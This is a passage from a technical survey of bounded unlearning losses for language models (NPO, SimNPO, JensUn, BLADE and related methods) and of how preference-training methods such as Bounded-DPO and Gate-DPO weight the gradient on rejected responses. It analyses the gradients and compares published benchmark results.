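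Fan and colleagues instead attribute the problem to NPO giving strongly memorised text a smaller weight because its reference probability is higher. That is true if two texts currently have the same probability, but each text starts at its own reference probability, where W = 1. Indeed, they also object that nearly all the weights are close to 1 in the first pass, so NPO starts out like gradient ascent and utility drops early. Even if every text starts with an equal weight, the reference model causes trouble because W does not depend on how far the text's probability still has to fall.

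The evidence for uneven unlearning is mixed. On the 5% task, NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 on the longer half. Both are far above the threshold, and each half has only about 100 questions, so the difference means little. The result for strongly memorised answers is more serious, since forget quality dropped to nearly zero.

They also trained a small GPT-2 model on artificial sequences that moved between ten states, then made it forget two groups of sequences. When one group's sequences were much shorter, NPO had to damage the retained sequences more to unlearn that group as well as a retrained model would. When the original model had never seen one of the groups, NPO was more likely to unlearn that group too much or the other too little.

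Fan and colleagues propose SimNPO, which replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token and therefore needs no reference model. On the 5% TOFU task, it reached a forget quality of 0.99 and a utility of 0.58, compared with 0.79 and 0.57 for NPO. But SimNPO also divides each answer's gradient by its length, so if the weight on the retain loss stays the same, that loss makes up a larger share of the update. Gradient difference also improved when they divided its forget gradients by length. Some of SimNPO's advantage may therefore come from dividing by length rather than from removing the reference model.

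*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) replies that SimNPO has no term to control how far the model moves from the original. In its experiments, models trained with SimNPO often drifted and lost much of their utility, even with a retain loss. NPO does have some control over this movement, but its loss, like DPO's, does not respond to drift on text outside its dataset.

A different reference model would meet the objection more directly. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) describes an NPO baseline, for models that process images and text, whose reference model was trained only on the retain set. R then measures the distance to a retrained model, and W stays above 1 until the text's probability falls to the retrained model's level. NPO still pushes the probability below that level. More importantly, a developer who already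 has such a reference model hardly needs unlearning. Even with this advantage, NPO was stable but less effective than the paper's own method, which removes selected neurons.

### Failures outside TOFU

Fan and colleagues also tested NPO on MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles and books. They measured how well the model could still answer questions about the material it was meant to retain. Gradient ascent reduced the score to 0 on both datasets. NPO reduced it from 54 to 38 on the news data and from 67 to 24 on the books, where only about a third of the original score remained.

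On the news data, it also left much of the knowledge it was supposed to remove. The model could no longer reproduce the articles word for word, but its score on questions about them fell only from 63 to 57, while a retrained model scored 33. A low likelihood for a passage does not guarantee that the model has forgotten the facts in it.

NPO also produced repetitive text in some experiments. Fan and colleagues found it in some answers to TOFU questions. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) asked a model unlearned with NPO about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks, and it answered with a string of abnormal repeated tokens. They compared nine methods for unlearning hazardous biology. Models unlearned with one group of methods, which included gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, lost so much ability that they answered very few general knowledge questions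 correctly.

A further test by Gu and colleagues shows how such damage can look like successful unlearning. They added "I don't know" as a fixed option to multiple-choice questions, and some models in this group chose it often. They then tried replacing the option with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, and also shuffled the order of the options. With shuffling, the high selection rates dropped towards chance, because the models had been choosing a position in the list. Their earlier choices were therefore not evidence that they recognised their own ignorance.

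*ShadowBench* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on a bounded loss alone. It reports perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on the text to be forgotten and in a separate check of general utility, where lower is better. It ran gradient difference and NPO with an additional penalty meant to keep the model's predictions close to the original model's, but ran gradient ascent without one.

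| Model | Method | Perplexity, forget text | Perplexity, utility check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gradient ascent | 128 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gradient difference | 70 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | NPO | 2,531 | 34 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gradient ascent | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gradient difference | 2 × 10⁹ | 27 |
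| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | NPO | 6,731 | 82 |

On Llama, NPO limited the rise in loss on the forget text, as intended. The average loss per token rose to 8.8 nats, compared with 24.6 under gradient ascent. But perplexity in the utility check was higher than under gradient ascent, so limiting the loss on the forget text did not limit the damage elsewhere. The Qwen comparison is less clear because the two runs stopped at different stages of unlearning. NPO had substantially reduced the model's ability to reproduce the answers it was meant to forget, while gradient ascent had hardly reduced it. Different learning rates or training lengths could change which method does better on either model.

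### Where NPO ranks

NPO does well in comparisons that use TOFU's two measures. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested six methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using the 1%, 5% and 10% tasks. For ordinary questions, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO (a form of preference optimisation that supplies alternative answers) gave the best combination of forget quality and utility, and clearly beat methods that only change the prompt. Results varied more for RMU, which pushes the model's internal representations of the forget text in a random direction.

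In *OpenUnlearning*, a larger comparison, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) placed NPO much lower. They gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on TOFU, scored the results for memorisation, privacy and utility, and used the harmonic mean of the three as the overall score. A higher memorisation score means that less knowledge remains. The privacy score uses membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a model was trained on a given text, and it is high when the unlearned model resembles a retrained one.

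| Method | Utility | Memorisation | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.99 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| AltPO | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

NPO's low rank comes entirely from its privacy score. If it had SimNPO's privacy score of 0.63 and its other scores were unchanged, its overall score would be 0.66, the highest in the table. Its utility of 0.99 shows no sign of collapse. Its memorisation score is well above the retrained model's, which suggests that training lowered the likelihood of the forget text too far, as one would expect from a loss with no stopping point. An attacker could then recognise the text by its unusually low likelihood.

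The tuning procedure may have made the overshoot worse. Dorna and colleagues selected settings by memorisation and utility alone, since the privacy score requires a retrained model. This can favour settings that push the forget text below the right level. The membership attacks were also fragile in their tests of the metrics, where just storing the model's weights at lower precision often changed the scores. They warn that combining the scores differently can produce a very different ranking.

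## Which other bounded losses replace gradient ascent in unlearning?

NPO bounds its loss by comparing the model with its original version. Other methods bound the loss through the model's current probabilities, train towards a chosen target, limit the weights, or avoid gradient ascent altogether. Most of them stop the loss from falling without limit, but some still damage the model, and others leave much of the unwanted knowledge in place.

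### A fading weight without a reference model

SimNPO, by Fan and colleagues, uses s = log π_θ(y|x)/|y|, the average log-probability over an answer's |y| tokens, in place of NPO's log-ratio. The loss is

L_SimNPO(θ) = −(2/β) E[log σ(−βs − γ)]

where γ is a margin, usually set to 0. The loss cannot fall below 0. Its gradient is the gradient of log π_θ(y|x) multiplied by

(2/|y|) · σ(βs + γ)

Fan and colleagues could not simply delete the reference model from NPO's weight, 2p^β/(p^β + p_ref^β), because setting p_ref = 0 makes the weight constant and reduces NPO to gradient ascent.

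With β = 0.7 and γ = 0, SimNPO's weight (ignoring the division by length) falls from 1 when the model is certain of every token to 0.08 when the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.01. A positive γ delays this decline, which Fan and colleagues warn can speed up the loss of utility.

Because the weight depends on the current probability, SimNPO concentrates on the answers the model remembers best. With β = 0.7, two 20-token answers with log-likelihoods of −2 and −40 have weights of 0.97 and 0.40 before dividing by length, whereas NPO would start both at 1.

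However, averaging over the answer's tokens can keep the weight high even when one token is already very unlikely. If the model is certain of 19 tokens in a 20-token answer and gives the remaining one, a name, a probability of one in a million, the weight is still 0.76 of its full value, so training keeps pushing the name's probability down. For a single token, SimNPO's weight fades as NPO's would if β were divided by the answer's length, which gives only 0.035 here.

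*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* proposes weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which gives each token its own weight:

L_WGA(θ) = E[Σ_t w_t log p_t], with w_t = p_t^α

Training treats w_t as a constant at each step, so the gradient with respect to the token's logit is p^α(1 − p). This is also the gradient of p^α/α, which can't fall below zero, so WGA is effectively minimising a bounded loss even though its formula contains log p. With α = 1, WGA minimises p, and as α approaches 0 it becomes gradient ascent. At p = 10⁻⁶, the gradient is about one millionth for α = 1 and one thousandth for α = 0.5.

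If training also differentiated the weight, instead of treating it as a constant, it would minimise p^α log p, which is lowest at p = e^(−1/α). For α = 1, this minimum is at p ≈ 0.37, so training would raise the probability of any unwanted token below that value.

SatImp, a related method from 2025, uses the weight p^β₁(1 − p)^β₂. The second factor reduces the weight on tokens the model predicts with near certainty. With both exponents at 1, the logit gradient is p(1 − p)², which peaks at p = 1/3 and is about one millionth both at p = 0.999 and at p = 10⁻⁶. Many near-certain tokens are grammatical words, and changing them less should help keep sentences intact. But a thoroughly memorised name would get the same tiny weight, so SatImp could start slowly on the text that most needs unlearning.

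SimNPO's clearest advantage over NPO was on the books in the MUSE benchmark, where Fan and colleagues used ICLM, a 7-billion-parameter model. On questions about the material to retain, SimNPO scored 48, NPO scored 24 and the original model scored 67. On the material to forget, SimNPO scored 0 and a model retrained without that material scored 29, so SimNPO removed more than retraining did. On the news articles, with Llama-2-7B, SimNPO's retention score was only 2 points higher than NPO's.

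### Bounded functions of a token's probability

The inverted hinge loss uses no logarithm. If p is the unwanted token's probability and q is the probability of its strongest competitor, the loss at that position is

L_IHL = 1 + p − q

It lies between 0 and 2 and reaches 0 only when the competitor has all the probability. Differentiating through the softmax gives

∂L_IHL/∂z_unwanted = p(1 − p + q)

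∂L_IHL/∂z_competitor = −q(1 − q + p)

The inverted hinge loss's gradient on the unwanted token's logit shrinks in proportion to that token's probability p, but its gradient on the competitor's logit does not. In the squeezing example, the four tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.099 and 0.001, and the last is unwanted. The gradient is only 0.0017 on the unwanted token's logit, but −0.21 on the logit of the competitor, which is the most likely token. One small step raises the competitor's logit and lowers those of the two middle tokens. It widens the gap between the top two logits by about 70% as much as a step of gradient ascent would. The loss can therefore concentrate probability long after the unwanted token has become unlikely.

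Garg and colleagues compare their own method with the inverted hinge loss on two benchmarks, using mostly published baseline results. On TOFU's 10% task with Phi-1.5, full fine-tuning on the inverted hinge loss and a retain loss kept a utility of 0.51 out of 0.52, but forget quality was only 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, meaning the model's answers did not resemble those of a retrained model. On the Training Data Extraction Challenge, which tests whether a model reproduces passages from its training data, the same loss cut the extraction score of GPT-Neo 1.3B from 67.6 to 0.7, while perplexity on ordinary text stayed at about 11.

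JensUn, introduced in *Unlearning That Lasts*, trains the model to answer forget-set questions with a refusal such as "No idea", repeated to match the length of the original answer. It measures the distance to this target with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. That is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how one distribution differs from another, of two distributions from their midpoint. If u is the probability of the refusal token, the loss at one position works out as

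L_JS = log 2 + ½[u log u − (1 + u) log(1 + u)]

which falls from log 2 at u = 0 to 0 at u = 1. The KL divergence to the same target is −log u, the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the refusal. Both have a floor of 0, but they start differently. The table adds up the absolute values of the gradients on all the logits.

| Probability of the refusal token | Jensen–Shannon gradient | KL gradient |
|---|---|---|
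| 0.000001 | 0.000014 | 2.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.0069 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.067 | 0.2 |

At the start of unlearning, the refusal is unlikely, and the retain loss has no gradient because the model still matches its original. *Unlearning That Lasts* argues that the KL loss therefore makes large, unopposed changes from which the model does not recover. Its measurements fit this account. The forget gradient under KL was much larger than the retain gradient early on, and answer quality dropped, whereas the two gradients stayed similar in size under Jensen–Shannon. The argument depends on the optimiser, because AdamW rescales the gradient and would take a first step of about the same size under either loss. With AdamW, any advantage has to come from later steps.

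The gradient on the forgotten token's logit is ½ · u · p · log[(1 + u)/u], which shrinks as that token's probability p falls. After the first position, training conditions on the refusal instead of the forgotten answer, so the loss never directly lowers the probability of the rest of that answer.

The main test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 100 questions about little-known history, such as the Cod Wars. A fact counted as forgotten only if the model failed on every rephrasing of the question, with and without other questions in the prompt. The win rate compares the unlearned model's answers to general questions with the original model's, so 0.5 means equal quality.

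| Method | Facts recalled (%) | Accuracy on retained facts (%) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Gradient difference | 2 | 47 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6 | 45 | 0.27 |
| SimNPO | 32 | 50 | 0.10 |
| KL to the refusal | 1 | 51 | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0 | 56 | 0.48 |

Comparing JensUn with KL is the most informative, since both train towards the same refusal. The difference between them grew after fine-tuning on unrelated data, when the KL model recalled 40% of the facts again and the JensUn model 3%. Fine-tuning on the retain set brought back 23% of the facts in the JensUn model, but only 3% if unlearning had run for twice as many steps.

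JensUn worked less well when used to remove knowledge of ten famous people from Phi-3 Mini. Accuracy on questions about them fell from 79% to 6%, but accuracy on questions the model should still have been able to answer also fell, from 61% to 42%.

### Training towards a fixed target

Fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers is the oldest method of this kind. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the refusal, which cannot fall below 0. At the first position, the gradient on the logit of the forgotten answer's first token equals that token's probability, so it shrinks as the token becomes less likely. As with other fine-tuning on a single correct response, the loss has no minimum at finite logits.

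The method is stable but often fails to remove the knowledge. In the Phi-3 experiment, a model fine-tuned on refusals still answered 75% of the questions about the ten people correctly in at least one phrasing, compared with 79% before. The forget set consists of paragraphs, so the model may have learned to refuse in only one format. The KL method in the previous table also trains on refusals, but it used five paraphrases of each question, and afterwards the model could recall almost none of the knowledge.

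Refusals can also spread to questions the model should still answer. On TOFU's 5% task, Fan and colleagues found that word overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.98 to 0.55 for the retained authors. Forget quality was only 2 × 10⁻⁹, partly because it compares the model with one that never saw the forgotten authors, which would invent answers instead of refusing. Refusals spread less with JensUn, where only 4.2% of 4,000 answers to related retain questions were refusals or degenerate text.

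BLADE, by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, sets a minimum level of uncertainty instead of a target answer. While the entropy H is below the threshold in its loss, max(0, τ log V − H), the gradient on the logit of a token with probability p is

p(H + log p)

This lowers every token with a probability above e^(−H) and raises every token below it. The formula doesn't depend on which token is unwanted, and it goes to zero as p does.

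The loss stops pushing at a threshold far from where a retrained model would be. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues set τ to 0.7, which for Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens gives a threshold of 8.2 nats, the entropy of a choice among 3,800 equally likely tokens. A model trained without any text about an author would still predict a place name after "was born in", so its entropy there would be lower.

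BLADE overshoots the retrained model on the 10% TOFU task with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The forgotten answers had an average probability of 0.009 and a word overlap of 0.04, compared with 0.12 and 0.38 for the retrained model. The paper's overall score keeps rising as these values fall, even below the retrained model's level, so BLADE gets 0.80 and the retrained model 0.68. BLADE's utility, 0.59, was as high as the retrained model's.

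Much of that utility comes from other parts of BLADE. Before each forgetting step, the method takes three steps on the retain set. It also raises the weight on the retain loss whenever that loss exceeds a budget, then lets the weight fall only slowly. In a test on the MUSE books with Llama-2-7B, removing this adaptive weight cut the score on retained knowledge from 0.66 to 0.09, even though the forgetting loss still had its floor and its stopping point.

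Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also swapped the forgetting loss while keeping the rest of BLADE. With gradient ascent, retained knowledge fell to 0.06. Raising entropy without a threshold left it at 0.60. With NPO, the model kept its knowledge but still reproduced almost all the text it should have forgotten. This is the opposite of a collapse, although they group it with the collapses. One possible cause is the length of the text, which came in chunks of up to 2,048 tokens. At β = 0.1, NPO's weight halves once a chunk's log-probability has dropped by 11 nats, which is about 0.005 nats per token for a full-length chunk. They ran each variant only once.

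Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, also describe their method as training on a softened label. Ordinary label smoothing moves some of the target probability from the correct class to the others. They spread the label over responses instead of tokens, pairing each forget example with K − 1 harmless examples on similar subjects. In the notation used here, the loss is

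(1 − r(K − 1)/K) · log π_θ(y_f|x_f) + (r/K) · Σ_k log π_θ(y_k|x_k)

where y_f is the text to forget, the y_k are the harmless responses and r is the smoothing rate. With r = 0 this is gradient ascent. A positive r makes the model unlearn the harmless responses too, which is hardly the aim. A negative r trains on them and strengthens the push on the forget text. With K = 5 and r = −4, for example, the forget text has a coefficient of 4.2 and each of the four harmless responses −0.8.

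Since r is at most 1, the coefficient of log π_θ(y_f|x_f) is always positive, and the loss is unbounded below. The gradient on an unwanted token doesn't shrink either. The method is a form of gradient difference with a carefully chosen retain set, which may well reduce the damage but does not remove its cause.

Pang and colleagues tested the method on TOFU's 1% task. With OPT-2.7B, forget quality rose from 0.05 under gradient ascent to 0.40 at r = −4, while utility fell slightly. With Phi-1.5, it rose from 0.054 to 0.097. Forget quality is a p-value, and because the task has only 40 questions, it can take only certain values. The two Phi-1.5 scores are adjacent possible values, corresponding to largest gaps of 12 and 11 questions between the two curves that the test compares. With Llama-2-7B, the best setting only equalled gradient ascent, at 0.007.

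### Limiting the weights

Garg and colleagues keep the ascent loss and change the adapters. In the feedforward layers, they pass each entry of LoRA's low-rank update AB^T through a bounded function before adding it to the frozen weights W₀:

W = W₀ + sin(ωAB^T)

with ω = 100. No entry of the update can then exceed 1 in size, however long training continues. They also tried tanh in place of the sine. When an entry reaches 1 or −1, the derivative of the sine is zero, so A and B no longer receive a push through that entry.

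The gradient on the unwanted token's logit is still 1 − p, as in ordinary gradient ascent. The sine's limit on the weights is also loose, because a 2,048 by 8,192 matrix can reach a Frobenius norm of 4,096. However, the limit does address the weight growth described in the paper's theorem, and the gradients stayed small in the paper's runs. Replacing the sine with ReLU, which has no upper bound, reduced utility to 0.02.

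With gradient difference on TOFU's 10% task, the sine version of Phi-1.5 reached a forget quality of 0.94 and a utility of 0.52, the same utility as the original model. The tanh version reached 0.34 and 0.49. The 0.94 is doubtful, because five runs in an appendix with the same model, task and adapter size averaged 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The paper also reports an average truth ratio of 0.48 on the forget set, the same as before unlearning, while the retrained model has 0.63. Forget quality compares the distributions of this ratio in the unlearned and retrained models, so such a high value is hard to reconcile with such different averages.

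The results for the larger Llama-3.1-70B conflict in a similar way. The text reports forget quality between 0.85 and 0.92, but the accompanying table has values between 0.42 and 0.48. The evidence that the gradients are stable is stronger than the evidence for how much forgetting improves.

### Memorising first and moving the other way

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, avoid ascent during training. They first make the model memorise the forget set even better, by minimising the ordinary prediction loss on it. A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. This produces weights θ_mem. They then start from the original weights θ_ref and move in the opposite direction:

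θ_forget = θ_ref + α(θ_ref − θ_mem)

The training loss is bounded below, and its gradient shrinks as the model memorises the text. The final update has a fixed length, which α controls.

The method is closely related to gradient ascent. If the model memorised the forget set in a single plain gradient step, the final update would be exactly one step of gradient ascent with the learning rate multiplied by α. With longer training the two methods diverge, because this one computes its gradients while the model is getting better at predicting the text.

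No loss constrains where the final move ends. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens and its logits change linearly with the weights. The unwanted token starts with a probability of 0.9, and memorisation raises it to 0.99. The final move lowers the probability from the original 0.9 to 0.45 with α = 1, and to 0.0006 with α = 4. A larger α would lower it further.

Huang and colleagues prove that the memorisation stage converges without collapse, but the proof covers θ_mem and not the model they deploy. They also assume that every context in the data has more than one possible continuation. This assumption is unlikely to hold in TOFU, where most partial answers occur only once.

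On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, forget quality rose from 0.015 at α = 0.5 to 0.063 at α = 4, then fell to 0.032 at α = 8. Averaging the forget model during training gave the best forget quality, 0.068, with a utility of 0.65. That forget quality is barely above the usual threshold of 0.05, and several older methods in the same comparison scored 0.054. Overlap on the retain set was more impressive, at 0.98 versus 0.90 for gradient ascent.

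The task vector, an earlier version of the idea, subtracts the weight changes learned in fine-tuning and has no retain penalty. Fan and colleagues found that it failed on MUSE. The model's score for reproducing the news articles it was meant to forget rose from 58 to 77, and its score for the books stayed at 99.

### Why the results do not give a ranking

Reported forget quality for the same method varies widely between papers. On TOFU's 1% task, Zhang and colleagues achieved near-perfect forget quality with NPO on Llama-2-7B-chat. Huang and colleagues report 0.007 for NPO with Llama-2-7B on what appears to be the same task, and Pang and colleagues report 0.003 for NPO with a retain loss. In both later papers, gradient ascent preserved almost all of the model's utility, so their training was evidently too short or too gentle to cause the collapse that the new methods are meant to prevent.

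SimNPO's results vary just as widely. It came first in the comparison by Dorna and colleagues, who tuned every method. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues mostly used default settings for their baselines, and on TOFU's 10% task, the answers SimNPO was supposed to remove still had an average probability of 0.84. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, SimNPO won only a tenth of the comparisons with the original model on the history questions but almost half in the experiment with Phi-3.

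Papers also differ on whether SimNPO includes a retain objective. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes it as working without an explicit one, whereas Fan and colleagues train it with one. JensUn keeps the model close to its original predictions on the retain set, gradient difference trains on the correct retain answers, and BLADE adjusts the retain weight during training. A comparison of complete methods is therefore weak evidence about the forgetting loss alone. Changing only the loss, as in the KL comparison and the BLADE ablation, gives better evidence, but few papers do it.

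The following table applies the three tests to the forgetting part of each method, without its retain loss.

| Method | Bounded below? | Does the gradient on the unwanted token's logit fade? | Finite stopping point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | yes | yes, slowly for one token in a long answer | no |
| WGA | yes | yes, as p^α | no |
| SatImp | yes | yes, and it is also small near p = 1 | no |
| Inverted hinge loss | yes | yes, but the push on the strongest competitor continues | no |
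| JensUn | yes | yes | no |
| "I don't know" answers | yes | yes | no |
| Label-smoothed ascent | no | no | no |
| Clamped entropy (BLADE) | yes | yes; other logits keep moving until the entropy threshold | yes |
| Ascent with bounded adapters | not by the loss; the adapters limit the weights | no | not in the logits; adapter entries can stop at their limit |
| Memorising and extrapolating | yes, during memorisation | no negative gradient in training | α fixes the length of the final move |

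## How is the rejected-response gradient clipped, gated or weighted in preference training?

DPO gives the chosen and rejected gradients the same weight, so when training stops lowering the rejected response's likelihood, it also stops raising the chosen one's. Several methods give the two gradients different weights by changing how the rejected response enters the margin. In small experiments, most of these methods keep the chosen response's likelihood from falling, but there is weaker evidence that they also improve the model's answers.

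Let R_w and R_l be the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Most of these methods keep DPO's loss, −log σ(βm), but replace the margin R_w − R_l with

m = R_w − h(R_l)

for some function h. Leaving out the common factor β, each training step then raises the chosen response's log-likelihood with weight σ(−βm) and lowers the rejected one's with weight σ(−βm) · h′(R_l), where h′ is the slope of h. In DPO, h(R) = R and the slope is always 1. A smaller slope weakens the push on the rejected response. If h also lets the rejected response add less to the margin, σ(−βm) fades later and the push on the chosen response lasts longer.

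### Bounded-DPO

In Bounded-DPO, Cho and colleagues replace the rejected response's probability with a mixture of its probabilities under the trained model and the reference model:

π_mix(y_l|x) = λπ_θ(y_l|x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l|x)

where λ lies between 0 and 1. If r_l is again the rejected response's probability divided by its reference probability, this gives

h(R_l) = log(λr_l + 1 − λ)

With λ = 1 the method is DPO, and with λ = 0 the loss does not depend on the rejected response. For λ between 0 and 1, h cannot fall below log(1 − λ). At λ = 0.5, the rejected response can therefore add at most 0.69 nats to the margin, however unlikely it becomes.

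The slope of h is λr_l/(λr_l + 1 − λ), which is proportional to r_l once r_l is small. Bounded-DPO's gradient on the rejected response therefore fades in proportion to that response's probability p, whereas DPO's fades only as p^β. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that DPO's gradient on the chosen response also fades as p^β when the rejected response becomes unlikely. In Bounded-DPO, the gradient on the chosen response stays close to its initial strength. The table assumes β = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and a chosen response whose probability has not changed.

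| Drop in the rejected log-likelihood (nats) | DPO, both responses | Bounded-DPO, chosen | Bounded-DPO, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.0032 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.00002 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

The chosen response's weight falls as its own likelihood rises. After a rise of 50 nats, the weight is about 0.006, so the sigmoid still limits how far training can go.

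Bounded-DPO stops pushing down long rejected responses very early. When the log-probability of a 100-token response has dropped by 5 nats, each token still has on average about 95% of its original probability, but the push has already fallen to about 1% of its initial strength. From then on, Bounded-DPO is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response with a fading weight. If that fine-tuning also raises the rejected response's probability above its reference level, the slope climbs towards 1 and the push returns.

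Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen response cannot lose much probability. If training starts at the reference model and the loss falls at every step, then

π_θ(y_w|x) ≥ (1 − λ) · π_ref(y_w|x)

If the loss is no higher than at the start, the margin is at least 0, so R_w is at least h(R_l), which is at least log(1 − λ). With λ = 0.5, the chosen response therefore keeps at least half its original probability. The paper also shows that the loss is lowest only when the chosen response has probability 1 and the rejected response has probability 0, which rules out the DPO minimisers that put nearly all probability on other text.

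Both results assume a dataset with a single preference pair. With more pairs, training lowers the average loss, but the loss on one pair can still rise. Even with two pairs and β = 0.1, one chosen response could lose up to about 11.7 nats if the loss on the other pair fell almost to zero. Training on small batches also raises the loss at some steps. The bound therefore explains why the method tends to protect the chosen response, but doesn't guarantee that it will in a real training run.

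In Cho and colleagues' 100-pass experiment with a small Qwen model, Bounded-DPO raised the chosen response's likelihood and lowered the rejected one's. The estimated divergence from the reference model was 177 for Bounded-DPO and 372 for DPO. When asked to solve X² + 3 = 12, the DPO model kept repeating one equation. The Bounded-DPO model made an error in its working but still reached 3 and −3.

### MinorDPO and TOPR

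MinorDPO, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a sharper version of the same idea:

h(R_l) = max(0, R_l)

The gradient lowers the rejected response's probability at full strength while the response is more likely than under the reference model, and stops once it is less likely. Bounded-DPO with λ = 0.5 is a smooth version of this rule, because its h equals log(1 + e^(R_l)) minus a constant. The log term is also half the NPO loss with β = 1.

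MinorDPO thus stops pushing down the rejected response once its likelihood falls to the level the reference model gives it. The reference model often gives the rejected response a higher likelihood than the chosen one. MinorDPO can then reverse that ranking only by raising the likelihood of the chosen response, or through the side effects of training on other pairs.

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR, 2025) applies a similar weight in reinforcement learning, where the training data are scored samples from an earlier model μ instead of preference pairs. Samples with positive scores keep their full weight. A sample with a negative score gets the weight

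min(1, π_θ(y|x)/μ(y|x))

so once the response is a tenth as likely as when μ generated it, it gets a tenth of the push. Below the level of μ, multiplying ∇log π_θ by this weight gives ∇π_θ/μ. The method then in effect minimises the probability itself, which has a floor of 0, instead of its logarithm. As in Bounded-DPO, the ratio covers the whole response, so for long samples the push can fade after a small change in each token.

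### A constant factor on the rejected log-ratio

Yang and colleagues' DPO-Shift (2025) sets h(R) = κR, with a factor κ below 1 that is the same for every pair at a given point in training. Another approach gives the two responses separate coefficients:

L = −log σ(β_w R_w − β_l R_l)

This is the same loss as DPO-Shift with β = β_w and κ = β_l/β_w. Yan and colleagues call their version Flex-DPO.

A constant factor κ < 1 scales down the push on the rejected response, but it also slows the growth of the margin m, so the shared weight σ(−βm) takes longer to shrink. The table compares standard DPO with the κ = 0.5 version, again for β = 0.1 and an unchanged chosen response.

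| Drop in the rejected log-likelihood (nats) | DPO, both responses | κ = 0.5, chosen | κ = 0.5, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.076 | 0.038 |

The factor halves the push at first. But once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 20 nats, the push is slightly stronger than DPO's, and after 50 nats it is almost six times as strong, because it fades as p^(κβ), more slowly than DPO's p^β. A constant factor therefore helps while the rejected response is still fairly likely, but it prolongs the push at very low probabilities, where squeezing does the most damage.

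Yan and colleagues also note that the rejected gradient first grows and then shrinks as β_l increases. If the chosen response's log-probability has not changed, the gradient peaks when β_l times the drop in the rejected response's log-probability is about 1.28. Lowering β_l from 0.1 to 0.08 therefore weakens the gradient after a drop of 10 nats but roughly doubles it after a drop of 50 nats.

The Flex-DPO paper fixes β_w at 0.1, lowers β_l, and scores poems on formal features such as line count and rhyme. Lowering β_l below 0.08 did not consistently improve the scores. The paper warns that a very small β_l makes training resemble supervised fine-tuning and can hurt generalisation. It also reports that Flex-DPO beat DPO on two sets of mathematics problems.

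Weakening only the rejected gradient, with κ below 1, can shrink the margin of the pair being trained on, however quickly that gradient fades. A small DPO step does not do this. Suppose the rejected response's gradient is twice the chosen one's, which can happen when the two answers share much of their text. With κ = 0.3, a step that raises the chosen log-likelihood by 0.4 raises the rejected one by 0.8, so the margin shrinks by 0.4.

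### Gate-DPO

*Gradient-Gated DPO* proposes a factor that depends on how unlikely the rejected response has become. Gate-DPO uses the margin

m = R_w − κR_l, with κ = σ(α(s − τ))

where s summarises the probabilities of the rejected response's tokens. The sequence gate uses their geometric mean, and the token gate uses their 10th percentile, the level below which a tenth of the tokens fall. The threshold τ sets where the gate is half closed, and α sets how sharply it closes.

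Training treats the gate κ as a constant at each step. If gradients also flowed through κ, training could widen the margin by making an unlikely rejected response more likely again, because this would open the gate.

The two gates behave very differently at their default settings. The sequence gate has τ = 0.1 and α = 50, so κ is 0.99 at a geometric mean of 0.2, 0.5 at 0.1, and 0.08 at 0.05, and cannot fall below 0.007. The token gate has τ = 0.005 with the same α, and because s is never negative, κ cannot fall below 0.44. In training, κ averaged between 0.58 and 0.69 for the token gate, so the gate is close to a constant factor of about 0.6.

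Even the sequence gate acts on fairly ordinary text. A geometric mean token probability of 0.1 is a perplexity of 10, which is not unusual when a small model scores text it did not generate. At the default threshold, the gate substantially weakened the rejected-response gradient on about 40% of the examples.

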